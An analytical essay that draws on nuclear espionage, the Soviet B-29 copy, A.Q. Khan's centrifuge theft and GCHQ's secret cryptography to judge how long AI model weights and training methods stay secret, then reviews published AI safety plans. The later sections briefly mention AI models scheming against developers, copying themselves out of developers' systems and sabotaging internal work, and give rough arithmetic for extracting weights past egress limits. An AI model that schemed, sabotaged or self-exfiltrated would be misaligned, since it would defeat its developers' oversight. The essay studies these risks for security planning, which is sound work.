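In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had this idea in 1933. After German chemists discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

He came close to succeeding, according to Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!", but in March 1939 he agreed to have the *Physical Review* hold back the group's papers. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that uranium could make a devastating bomb or that anyone could hide such important results, but he agreed to cooperate.

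Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They disliked secrecy on principle, expected someone else to publish first, and needed credit for their discoveries to raise money. A mistaken American press release had convinced them that the main result was already public. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

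Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. In June, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen papers on fission. Within weeks, and without any government involvement, it controlled everything American physicists published on the subject.

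German scientists measured graphite themselves later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

That probably gives secrecy too much credit. Fermi's silence helped because the Germans had made a mistake and never checked it. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in the *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans apparently didn't notice. The German programme also used inefficient reactor layouts until the last months of the war, and Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, says the German government never gave the programme a coherent strategy.

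### How the project guarded its work

General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942. At its peak in June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, and Ord cites an estimate that 500,000 worked on it at some point. Most of them were at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington. The bomb designers worked at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico.

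Groves relied heavily on compartmentalisation. Staff learned only what their own jobs required, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Scientists at Los Alamos could talk more freely because the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings to discuss one another's problems. The authorities also censored the press, opened letters and listened to telephone calls. One counterintelligence agent worked undercover as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

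Manhattan Project agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to an internal history described in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). But Groves's security forces caught no spies at Los Alamos, according to Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015).

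*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons why the project was vulnerable to spies. Groves was very worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget, and he later argued that his security staff had concentrated on careless talk rather than disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for finding spies, but they were hostile to each other. Many of the best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, and the project needed too many of them to turn them all away.

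### What the spies passed on

The table uses details from Ord and from *Oscar Seborer* by Carr (2020), a Los Alamos historian. The plutonium bomb works by implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it sets off a chain reaction. An initiator at the centre supplies the first neutrons.

| Spy | Position | What the Soviet Union received |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | September 1941: a summary of Britain's research on the bomb |
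| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos, aged 19 | October 1944: a description of the implosion bomb |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | September 1945: details of the shaped explosives and the initiator |
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior physicist in the British programme, then at Los Alamos | By October 1945: a very detailed account of the implosion bomb, after earlier British secrets |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Probably 1945: details of the initiator |
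| Alan Nunn May | British physicist working in Canada | Documents and tiny samples of uranium |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos | Unknown, but he could have described the circuit that fired the explosives |

Compartmentalisation worked fairly well against the junior spies. Carr thinks Seborer would have learned almost nothing about plutonium production or the weapon's physics, and that Greenglass knew about as little. It restricted Fuchs much less. He attended meetings across the laboratory's divisions, knew something about the work of every major group, and had helped design one of the uranium plants. Yuli Khariton, a leading Soviet bomb scientist, later suggested that Fuchs deserved a medal.

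Very few spies did this damage. Ord's figures imply that 2,000 to 5,000 scientists worked at Los Alamos, so the four known spies there were at most 0.2 per cent of them, less than half the rate Dean assumes for AI companies.

The Americans learned most of this years too late. Venona, a project to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables, exposed Fuchs in August 1949, the month of the Soviet test, through messages sent in 1944. He confessed in January 1950. That August, AFSA (1950), the American codebreaking agency, wrote that the FBI had identified and arrested every major figure in the spy ring. But Hall was still free, and he never faced charges, partly because a trial would have revealed that the Americans could read Soviet messages. Historians didn't publicly identify Seborer until 2019.

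### How much time espionage saved

Stalin chose to copy the American approach because he thought it would be the fastest and most reliable. Two spies had independently supplied the implosion design, which reassured the Soviet scientists that it wasn't a trap. The scientists were careful because they expected to be executed if the first test failed.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from nothing to five years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway wrote that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies that spying saved two to three years. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. The five-year figure comes from a biography of the spy Melita Norwood, which History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* calls controversial.

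At the other extreme, the historian Michael Gordin argues that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that it may have saved them no time, though it did spare them a lot of uncertainty. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to quantify because the Soviets redid all the work. But checking a design that works is usually easier than inventing one, so espionage seems more likely to have saved one to three years than none.

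By Holloway's dates, espionage cut the American monopoly from six or seven years to four, a reduction of between a third and two-fifths. The Americans didn't know how long their lead would last. According to the CIA, an October 1946 intelligence estimate predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. That is close to Holloway's estimate for a programme without spies, but anyone who relied on the 1953 date would have had nearly four years less lead than expected.

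### Why the copy took four years

Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, after Hiroshima, and Fuchs's detailed account of the bomb arrived within about two months. The Soviet Union then took nearly four years to build one, whereas the Americans had taken three years after making a major commitment. Much of the delay came from the need for uranium and factories.

Design made up a small share of the American project's cost. According to Ord, Oak Ridge accounted for 60 per cent, Hanford for 20 per cent, and Los Alamos for only 4 per cent. The cost of the Los Alamos work understates its importance, because few people in the world could have done it, but a country that stole the design still had to build the factories.

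Uranium was also scarce. In 1943 the Soviet programme had a couple of tonnes, while a graphite reactor needed about 50. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. The Soviet Union found more uranium in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, where it used prison labour in the mines, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. The lower estimates of the time saved by all the spying are also about a year.

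Espionage also weakened the attempt to control uranium. The simplest kind of bomb uses enriched uranium, which would have been slow and expensive to make from the low-grade ore the Soviet Union had. Reactors could turn the same ore into plutonium more easily, but a plutonium bomb needed implosion. That was the hardest part of the design, and spies supplied it to the Soviet Union.

### What the Americans published themselves

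Less than a week after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. It described uranium enrichment, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion. Groves expected much of what it described to leak anyway once thousands of staff returned to civilian life. Publishing an approved account let him set a clear limit on what they could disclose and threaten to prosecute anyone who revealed more.

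Gordin thinks Groves's critics were more right than wrong to object. The report gave Soviet engineers a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for training thousands of new workers. The first printing mentioned that reactors can be poisoned by their own waste products. The second left this out, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line realised that the problem must be important.

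Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb could work. Before that, any government that funded a programme risked spending a fortune on a weapon that could not be built.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and is far more powerful than an atomic bomb. When Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, the leading American idea was to use an atomic bomb to heat one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the hope that fusion would spread to the other end.

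The 1946 design for a hydrogen bomb didn't work. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that new calculations had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) quotes his conclusion that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". The working design, which Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller devised in 1951, uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate capsule of fusion fuel.

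Teller thought Fuchs had been more useful than that. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that Fuchs had worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on an earlier design that also used radiation for compression, and that Soviet archives show he passed on the details. The United States tested the new design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own version three years later.

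Some people suspect that a later spy supplied the design. One book claims there was one at Los Alamos, but historians called its case sketchy, according to History News Network. Hirsch and Mathews propose that Soviet scientists worked out the principle from signs of extreme compression in the fallout from the 1952 test. British scientists did learn it this way from a later Soviet test. But Hirsch and Mathews wrote before the Soviet archives opened, and their case relies mostly on what a skilled team could have found.

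Wellerstein and Geist offer a simpler explanation. They suggest that Soviet designers developed the two-stage bomb largely through their own work, perhaps with some help from Fuchs's early information. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested the Sloika, a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel that was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. The first Soviet sketch of the two-stage bomb shows an atomic bomb and a Sloika inside a heavy box, which suggests that the designers built on the Sloika, though American experts have often dismissed it as a dead end.

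The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States with the atomic bomb, even though it had stolen the design. It was three years behind with the hydrogen bomb, for which it had much less stolen information. By then it had reactors, uranium and experienced designers. Once a rival has that capacity, keeping a design secret may not hold it back for long.

### What carries over to AI

Ord concludes that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within two months to two years of each breakthrough. He therefore thinks safety research has to proceed alongside capabilities research rather than wait until the developer has a final lead over its rivals. His range is too wide to settle whether a six-month pause would work, because the ideas could leak early enough to ruin the pause or long after it had ended.

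The Soviet Union also had an unusual advantage because many educated foreigners believed in its cause. Few researchers today feel that way about a rival government, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that nationalism, money or a belief in open-source software could motivate spies instead. The danger of a spy like Fuchs applies more directly to AI, because the staff in charge of a developer's largest training runs may know nearly as much about its methods as Fuchs knew about the bomb.

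The bomb is a much worse guide to the theft of weights. Nunn May gave the Soviet Union 162 micrograms of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 400 million times as much enriched uranium, 64 kilograms. Soviet scientists could study the sample but not copy it, whereas a thief can copy weights for almost nothing and needs only chips to run them.

A stolen bomb design is more like a stolen training method than stolen model weights, because the thief still has to build the product. China would probably need much less time than the Soviet Union's four years, because it already has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, while the Soviet Union had no working reactor in 1945. A shortage of chips would still hold China back, much as a shortage of uranium limited the number of Soviet bombs.

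Stolen weights would also be much easier to check than stolen bomb data. Soviet scientists spent years confirming that the American data were correct, but a thief can test a stolen model within hours of getting it running. Gordin's argument that theft may save no time could apply to some algorithmic secrets, but hardly to weights.

The Soviet case also shows that a government can steal a technology before taking it seriously. Soviet intelligence had Britain's research in 1941, but in 1943 the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the Americans were about to test their first bomb, and the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria doubted his own intelligence reports. By the time Stalin decided to race for the bomb, his spies had already collected much of what he needed.

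## Other strategic secrets and how long they lasted

The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb from a stolen design. Other rivals have started with a finished machine, blueprints, thousands of stolen documents or only their own ideas. Some caught up within a few years, and others never did.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

On 29 July 1944, an American B-29, the most modern bomber of the Second World War, made an emergency landing at Vladivostok. It was the first of three that the Soviet Union interned that year, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the USSR*. Stalin wanted a copy in mass production within two years. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one aircraft apart, kept another intact for reference and used the third for training and test flights.

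The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* says the air force had not expected a Soviet-designed bomber of this kind until the early 1950s, so copying probably saved one to four years.

Copying the B-29 was difficult even with three aircraft to study. About 900 Soviet factories and research institutes took part, and they had to reproduce alloys that were new to them. Soviet engineers had a head start on the engine, because they had already developed a suitable one from an American engine they had built under licence. A country without an aircraft industry might not have been able to build a copy even after studying the three B-29s for years.

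### Why a modern fighter is harder to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's new *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to build fighter jets as good as America's, even though it had apparently downloaded a lot of data on the F-35 in 2007. Twelve years after that, the Gillis wrote in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that China still lagged in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software.

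A modern fighter has many systems that all have to work almost perfectly. The Gillis point out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for an aircraft with one engine. Suppose a machine has 100 parts and fails if any of them fails. If each part has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the machine works about 90 per cent of the time. If the parts in a copy are ten times as likely to fail, the copy works only about 37 per cent of the time. Stolen drawings may show the shape of a part without showing how to make it reliably.

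Complexity may not be the whole explanation, though. Germany was already a leading industrial country when it copied the *Dreadnought*, while China started far behind the United States.

China may also have caught up since. The think tank CNAS warned in 2019 that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did. The Spectator opinion piece *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* claims that China has caught up with the West and even overtaken it. If so, the Gillis were too pessimistic about China's progress. They could still be right about theft, because China could have caught up through its own research and manufacturing.

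### Tacit knowledge

Copiers often lack tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and have never fully written down. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it. Explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, symbols or computer files, is much easier to steal.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) investigated how much tacit knowledge it takes to build a nuclear bomb. They interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programmes. If explicit knowledge were enough, any country with a detailed design and the nuclear material could build a bomb fairly easily.

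In 1947 Britain set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb. It had a detailed design and the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the study, reports that the copy still took five years, longer than the original. Early plans allowed for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on weapons alone. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their moulds, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

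The US laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952, could read everything Los Alamos had written about bomb design, but its first two tests failed badly. Lack of experience may not have been the only reason, because Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of bomb.

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out weaknesses in their own evidence. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to emphasise judgement that only testing could teach. Most countries also had to produce uranium or plutonium while they worked on the design, so nobody knows how long the design would have taken by itself.

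Pakistan may be an exception. American officials said that China had given it a tested bomb design. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* cites press reports that in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. If the reports are right, a shortage of nuclear material can't explain that delay.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme down but doesn't usually stop it. The advantage of having this knowledge also fades as people build skills into machines. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it.

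### Khan and the centrifuge

Pakistan made up for some of the skills it lacked by buying parts from foreign companies. It wanted gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the type of uranium that bombs need. URENCO, a consortium of British, Dutch and German companies, was developing them in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for URENCO.

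*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, describes several security failures. A security officer let Khan work on the project without telling the commission that had to approve anyone from outside the three countries. Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge, took documents home and asked colleagues to photograph drawings for him. The file gives no reason to think he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1974, the year India tested a nuclear device. If he decided to spy only then, even thorough vetting in 1972 would have found nothing.

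FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work in October 1975. Two months later he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005). By July 1976 he had his own laboratory. The seriousness of what he had done became known only in 1979.

The list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the blueprints. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, say Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help, and that the country still depended on imported spare parts and materials in 2006. Even with this help, Pakistan may have needed nearly a decade to produce highly enriched uranium. The encyclopaedia article *Khan Research Laboratories* dates the first production to 1985, though the programme's secrecy makes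 any date uncertain.

Khan then sold the technology to other countries. Iran became his first major customer in 1987, and the designs and sample parts let it skip many difficult research steps. North Korea also bought from him. Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges, which required about a million parts in total, and received most of the drawings for a nuclear weapon. In October 2003, Western governments seized a shipment of parts, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. It had not yet received enough parts to assemble any of the advanced centrifuges.

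Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubts that secrecy could have stopped the spread of centrifuges for long. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) looks at the history of centrifuges in 20 countries and concludes that nearly any state can now build a basic one without foreign help. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barriers gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Managing a research programme remains hard, and he thinks that difficulty held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

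Kemp's view is compatible with the claim that Pakistan needed help in the 1970s. An earlier American study had concluded that a relatively underdeveloped country could build a secret centrifuge plant but would need outside help to do it quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Khan's theft probably gave Pakistan centrifuges years before it could have developed them itself.

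### Soviet theft of microelectronics

The Soviet Union stole far more than Khan did and still couldn't catch up in computing. In 1970, the KGB set up a directorate to collect Western technology through a network of officers called Line X. Weiss reports in *The Farewell Dossier* that Line X obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Soviet officials asked for. Some officers travelled with trade and scientific delegations. One visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

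Western governments had only suspicions until 1981, when a KGB officer named Vladimir Vetrov, codenamed Farewell, gave French intelligence 4,000 documents about the programme.

Weiss, who worked on the American response, says the Soviet Union was more than a decade behind Western standards in computers and microelectronics when the theft began. In 1994, Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, put the gap at 15 years. These are rough estimates by different people, so they don't prove that the gap grew, but the theft hadn't closed it. The theft may have kept the gap from growing more, since Weiss thought Soviet researchers were relying largely on Western work.

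Soviet factories were badly organised, had poor quality control and struggled to turn laboratory results into products. The United States also refused to sell the Soviet Union its most powerful computers. Meanwhile, Western chips kept improving quickly. A country that needs ten years to get a stolen design into production stays ten years behind, no matter how many designs it steals.

The United States also made the stolen technology less useful. In January 1982, Weiss proposed supplying Line X with products that looked genuine but would later fail. The CIA and other agencies then supplied altered computer chips, faulty turbines and misleading plans. Weiss expected the operation to work even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet officials would then distrust everything they had stolen. He calls it a great success, but he is not a neutral judge because the operation was his idea.

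An AI developer could plant false training methods in the same way. This would work best with methods that are expensive to test, since a rival could check others in small training runs before relying on them.

### Public-key cryptography

A rival can sometimes reproduce a secret without stealing it or building factories. In ordinary encryption, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Much of internet security depends on public-key cryptography.

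James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ wrote in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson described another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret.

Researchers outside government soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published their version in 1976. Researchers at MIT then announced RSA, which was essentially the method Cocks had found four years earlier, according to The Aperiodical. GCHQ did not publicly claim the discoveries until December 1997 (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*).

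GCHQ therefore kept its work secret for 27 years, but was ahead by only about six years on Ellis's basic idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's. It seems to have gained little from that lead. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* says the agency was reportedly unsure the method was secure and so was reluctant to use it.

Even a two-year lead would be long enough for a plan with a six-month pause. But an AI method is likely to stay secret for less time, because thousands of researchers now look for better ways to train AI, while few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s.

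### Thefts and secrets that nobody knows about

Historians can study only discovered thefts and revealed secrets, so many successful thefts may be missing from the record. If Vetrov had stayed loyal, Line X might have remained only a suspicion for many more years.

URENCO may also have missed a later theft. According to Arms Control Wonk's *When Did Pakistan Stop Theiving?*, one of Pakistan's later centrifuges resembled a model that URENCO developed between 1979 and 1983, several years after Khan left.

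Well-kept secrets may be missing too. GCHQ's work is known because the agency chose to publish it, long after others had found the same methods. If nobody had rediscovered them, the agency might still be keeping them secret, and historians would not know about a lead that lasted for decades.

The known cases can't show how often protection works. They leave out undiscovered thefts, which makes secrets look safer than they are, and secrets that nobody has revealed, which makes them look less safe. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

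These cases show that victims can take years to understand that they have been robbed. They took about four years after Khan's departure, and 11 years after the KGB set up its new directorate. International inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in 2003, about 16 years after Iran became Khan's first major customer. An AI developer that paused for six months might not learn of a theft until long after the pause had ended.

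### Which cases resemble weights and which resemble methods

| Technology | What the rival obtained | How long the rival took | What else it needed | Closest parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | Three working aircraft | Under three years to the first flight, about five to service | An aircraft industry, an engine and new alloys | Weights |
| Uranium centrifuge | Blueprints, a supplier list and Khan's experience | About ten years to highly enriched uranium, by one account | Foreign parts and materials | Algorithmic secrets taken by an insider |
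| Public-key cryptography | Nothing from GCHQ | Two to six years to rediscover | Good mathematicians | A compact algorithmic secret |
| Soviet microelectronics | Thousands of documents and samples | Never caught up | Better factories and quality control | A steady flow of stolen algorithmic secrets |
| Modern fighter | Data on the F-35 | Still behind after 12 years, according to the Gillis | Engines, software and the ability to make all the systems work together | The complete method for a large training run |

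Algorithmic secrets vary too much for any one of these cases to be a good guide. A simple idea can spread the way public-key cryptography did, without any theft. The complete method for training a frontier model is more like the design of a fighter aircraft, because many parts have to work together and some of the necessary skill may be tacit.

Chinese AI companies are much better prepared to use stolen methods than Pakistan was to build centrifuges or the Soviet Union was to make advanced chips. Their models are about seven months behind the American frontier, so they must have most of the necessary skills. They could probably start using many stolen methods within months, as far as their chip supply allows.

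The B-29 is the closest match to stolen model weights, because the Soviet Union had the finished product and could fly it immediately. But the Soviets needed hundreds of factories and institutes to build more, whereas copying weights costs almost nothing. A thief with weights also needs much less tacit knowledge, because running a model is easier than training one.

Stolen weights could also spread much faster than centrifuges did. Khan found his first major customer about 12 years after he left the Netherlands, and his network then had to ship heavy equipment across several countries. A thief could sell a copy of the weights or publish them online on the day of the theft.

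## What published plans assume about security

A plan that depends on keeping weights or secrets safe should specify what it protects and from whom. It should also specify how capable AI will be when the protection must be ready, roughly when that will be, and what the developer will do if the protection is late. Few published plans cover all of this.

### AI 2027's security schedule

AI 2027 is a forecast rather than a recommendation, but it gives dates. Dean's supplement follows two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, to the end of 2027. In the supplement, a company reaches a given security level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months.

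| Period | Weights at the leading American companies | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | WSL2, though Google may have reached WSL3 | A $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get important ones |
| 2025 | WSL2 | Little change |
| 2026 | Rises to WSL3 as companies restrict fast connections out of their data centres | Not safe from an OC3 attack; about 2,000 people have access |
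| Early 2027 | China steals the most advanced model, and OpenBrain responds by moving to WSL4 | Access starts to shrink |
| Rest of 2027 | The government helps OpenBrain climb towards WSL5 | About 200 people have access, then 100; a spy remains until August |
| 2028 | WSL5 | SSL5, after three to six months of moving researchers and cutting network connections |

Dean expects companies to improve their security only when they have a reason to. In 2025 they had little reason, because open-weight models were close behind and researchers benefited from easy access to the weights. In 2026, models begin to speed up AI research, which makes a lead more valuable. But the government gets involved only after a theft, so the protection needed by a plan that depends on keeping a lead comes most of a year too late.

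Even this schedule is optimistic in places. Dean assumes the American government learns of the theft within a month, whereas URENCO's partners took about four years to grasp what Khan had done. He also assumes a top-priority government effort can get from WSL3 to WSL5 in about 12 months. On the other hand, he expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026. That apparently hadn't happened by September, when the American agencies' warning about distillation named six separate companies.

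The two-month test is too short for a developer that plans to pause for six months. In the scenario, OpenBrain reacts to the theft by closing many of its data centres' fast connections, so that a similar theft would take more than three months. That passes Dean's test, but a thief who started on the first day of a six-month pause could still finish well before the end.

Dean partly based his forecasts on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Respondents strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. Many thought SL5 would take more than six months even if the government treated it as a top priority. They found it plausible that a group of 200 closely watched employees would still include a spy or someone acting under pressure. People who attend such workshops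 probably worry about theft more than other security experts do. The polls also don't independently confirm the forecasts, because the forecasts are partly based on them.

In the scenario, China steals the weights of only one major model, Agent-2. A co-author later said that whether to include a second theft had been a toss-up. The team left it out partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so it had less to gain.

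An outside researcher who commented on a draft now thinks China would probably have stolen the weights again. He trusts egress limits less than he used to, because developers are getting more of their gains from reinforcement learning on smaller models, and because thieves may be able to compress a model further. The scenario's next model, Agent-3, is about 10 terabytes. If the limits made the full file take three months to steal, a copy a quarter the size would take just over three weeks.

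### Greenblatt's plans and the lead each one needs

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they require and how much time they leave for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with very little support and limited computing power.

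A theft can shorten a developer's lead enough to move it from one plan down to the next. Suppose the United States has a two-year lead under Plan B, and a rival steals its best model and needs two months to get it running. If the United States then pauses, it has two months before the rival catches up, the bottom of the range for Plan C. Bad security therefore does the most damage under Plan B, while a Plan C developer with a two-month lead would lose almost nothing.

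A developer also has to withstand more attacks to keep a longer lead. Suppose it just meets Dean's standard, attackers keep trying, and each two-month period is independent. The chance that the weights stay safe is then 79 per cent over nine months, 74 per cent over a year, 40 per cent over three years and 5 per cent over the ten years of Plan A. Real defences can improve over time, but so can attackers. A level of security that looks adequate for Plan C may be much too low for Plan B.

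AI 2040's roadmap for a responsible leader is a version of Plan C, and it covers what to do if security is bad. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, American companies might then slow down early and advance only as fast as China would by default. If leaked American models and methods drive most of China's progress, slowing down would also slow China, so the companies would give up almost nothing for the extra time.

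This is a clever way to use a bad situation, but it depends on good coordination among American companies and slow independent progress in China. It also works much less well near the end, because a rival that has stolen a model that can automate AI research no longer needs the leader to keep making discoveries.

### What AI 2040's Plan A protects

AI Futures Project also calls its main recommendation Plan A, but it protects weights and secrets very differently. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the two governments can inspect each other's computing, and almost all AI research becomes public. The weights still need protection from states, because a leak would help secret projects and make misuse easier. According to the plan, this protection will probably become necessary once AI systems match top human experts.

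The plan would make algorithms public largely so that outside experts could check the safety case. It also treats SL5 for algorithmic secrets as extremely difficult. Its rough guess is that 14 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak even if researchers and auditors were confined to a secure data centre with no outside communication.

The plan's proposed limit on outgoing data looks too loose to protect the weights by itself. It would let a data centre send out about 1 megabyte a second, or 86 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief could extract a 2-terabyte model in just over three weeks, or a 4-bit copy in six days. The plan also copies all outgoing data to a public database, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as legitimate research. That would make theft harder, but the plan would depend on someone noticing the disguised weights.

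### Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) sets out a plan for a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but he was giving his personal view.

He sets two minimum requirements. When AI can replace a top researcher, the weights must have SL4 protection or better. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully, meaning secretly working against its developers. He also wants the company to stop intruders from retraining a model on the company's computers and to protect its algorithmic secrets, though he doesn't set a separate level for them.

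Hobbhahn requires security for reasons beyond preserving a lead. If someone steals the model, the developer cannot ensure that the thief uses its safety methods. The same problem arises if the model copies itself out of the developer's systems. He thinks most other safety work would have much less effect in either case.

He chose SL4 partly because he doubted that a company could implement all of RAND's SL5 recommendations within two or three years. He also warned that some measures needed when AI research is automated may take years to develop, so they will be ready in time only if a company starts on them before they seem necessary.

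Brass pointed out in a reply to Hobbhahn that if companies reach only SL4, a top cyber power that makes the weights a first priority should be expected to get them. In Hobbhahn's plan, the American government protects the project, but perhaps not at the highest possible level. The plan therefore relies either on no state making the weights a first priority or on the government providing more than SL4.

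### How Anthropic's policy changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger protection as models passed certain thresholds. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher needed the company's ASL-3 security standard. A model that dramatically accelerated AI progress needed at least ASL-4, which was supposed to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic expected that such a model might need even stronger security, but it never set out ASL-4 in detail.

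ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that singled out Anthropic, and employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this stage came mainly from users getting around safeguards and from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company. Those priorities are reasonable for those dangers, but they leave out targeted theft by a rival state, which is the theft that would matter most to a plan that depends on keeping a lead.

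The 2025 policy set strict rules for what would happen if Anthropic couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic could use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as an isolated network. If that also failed, it would delete the weights, and it would pause training any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

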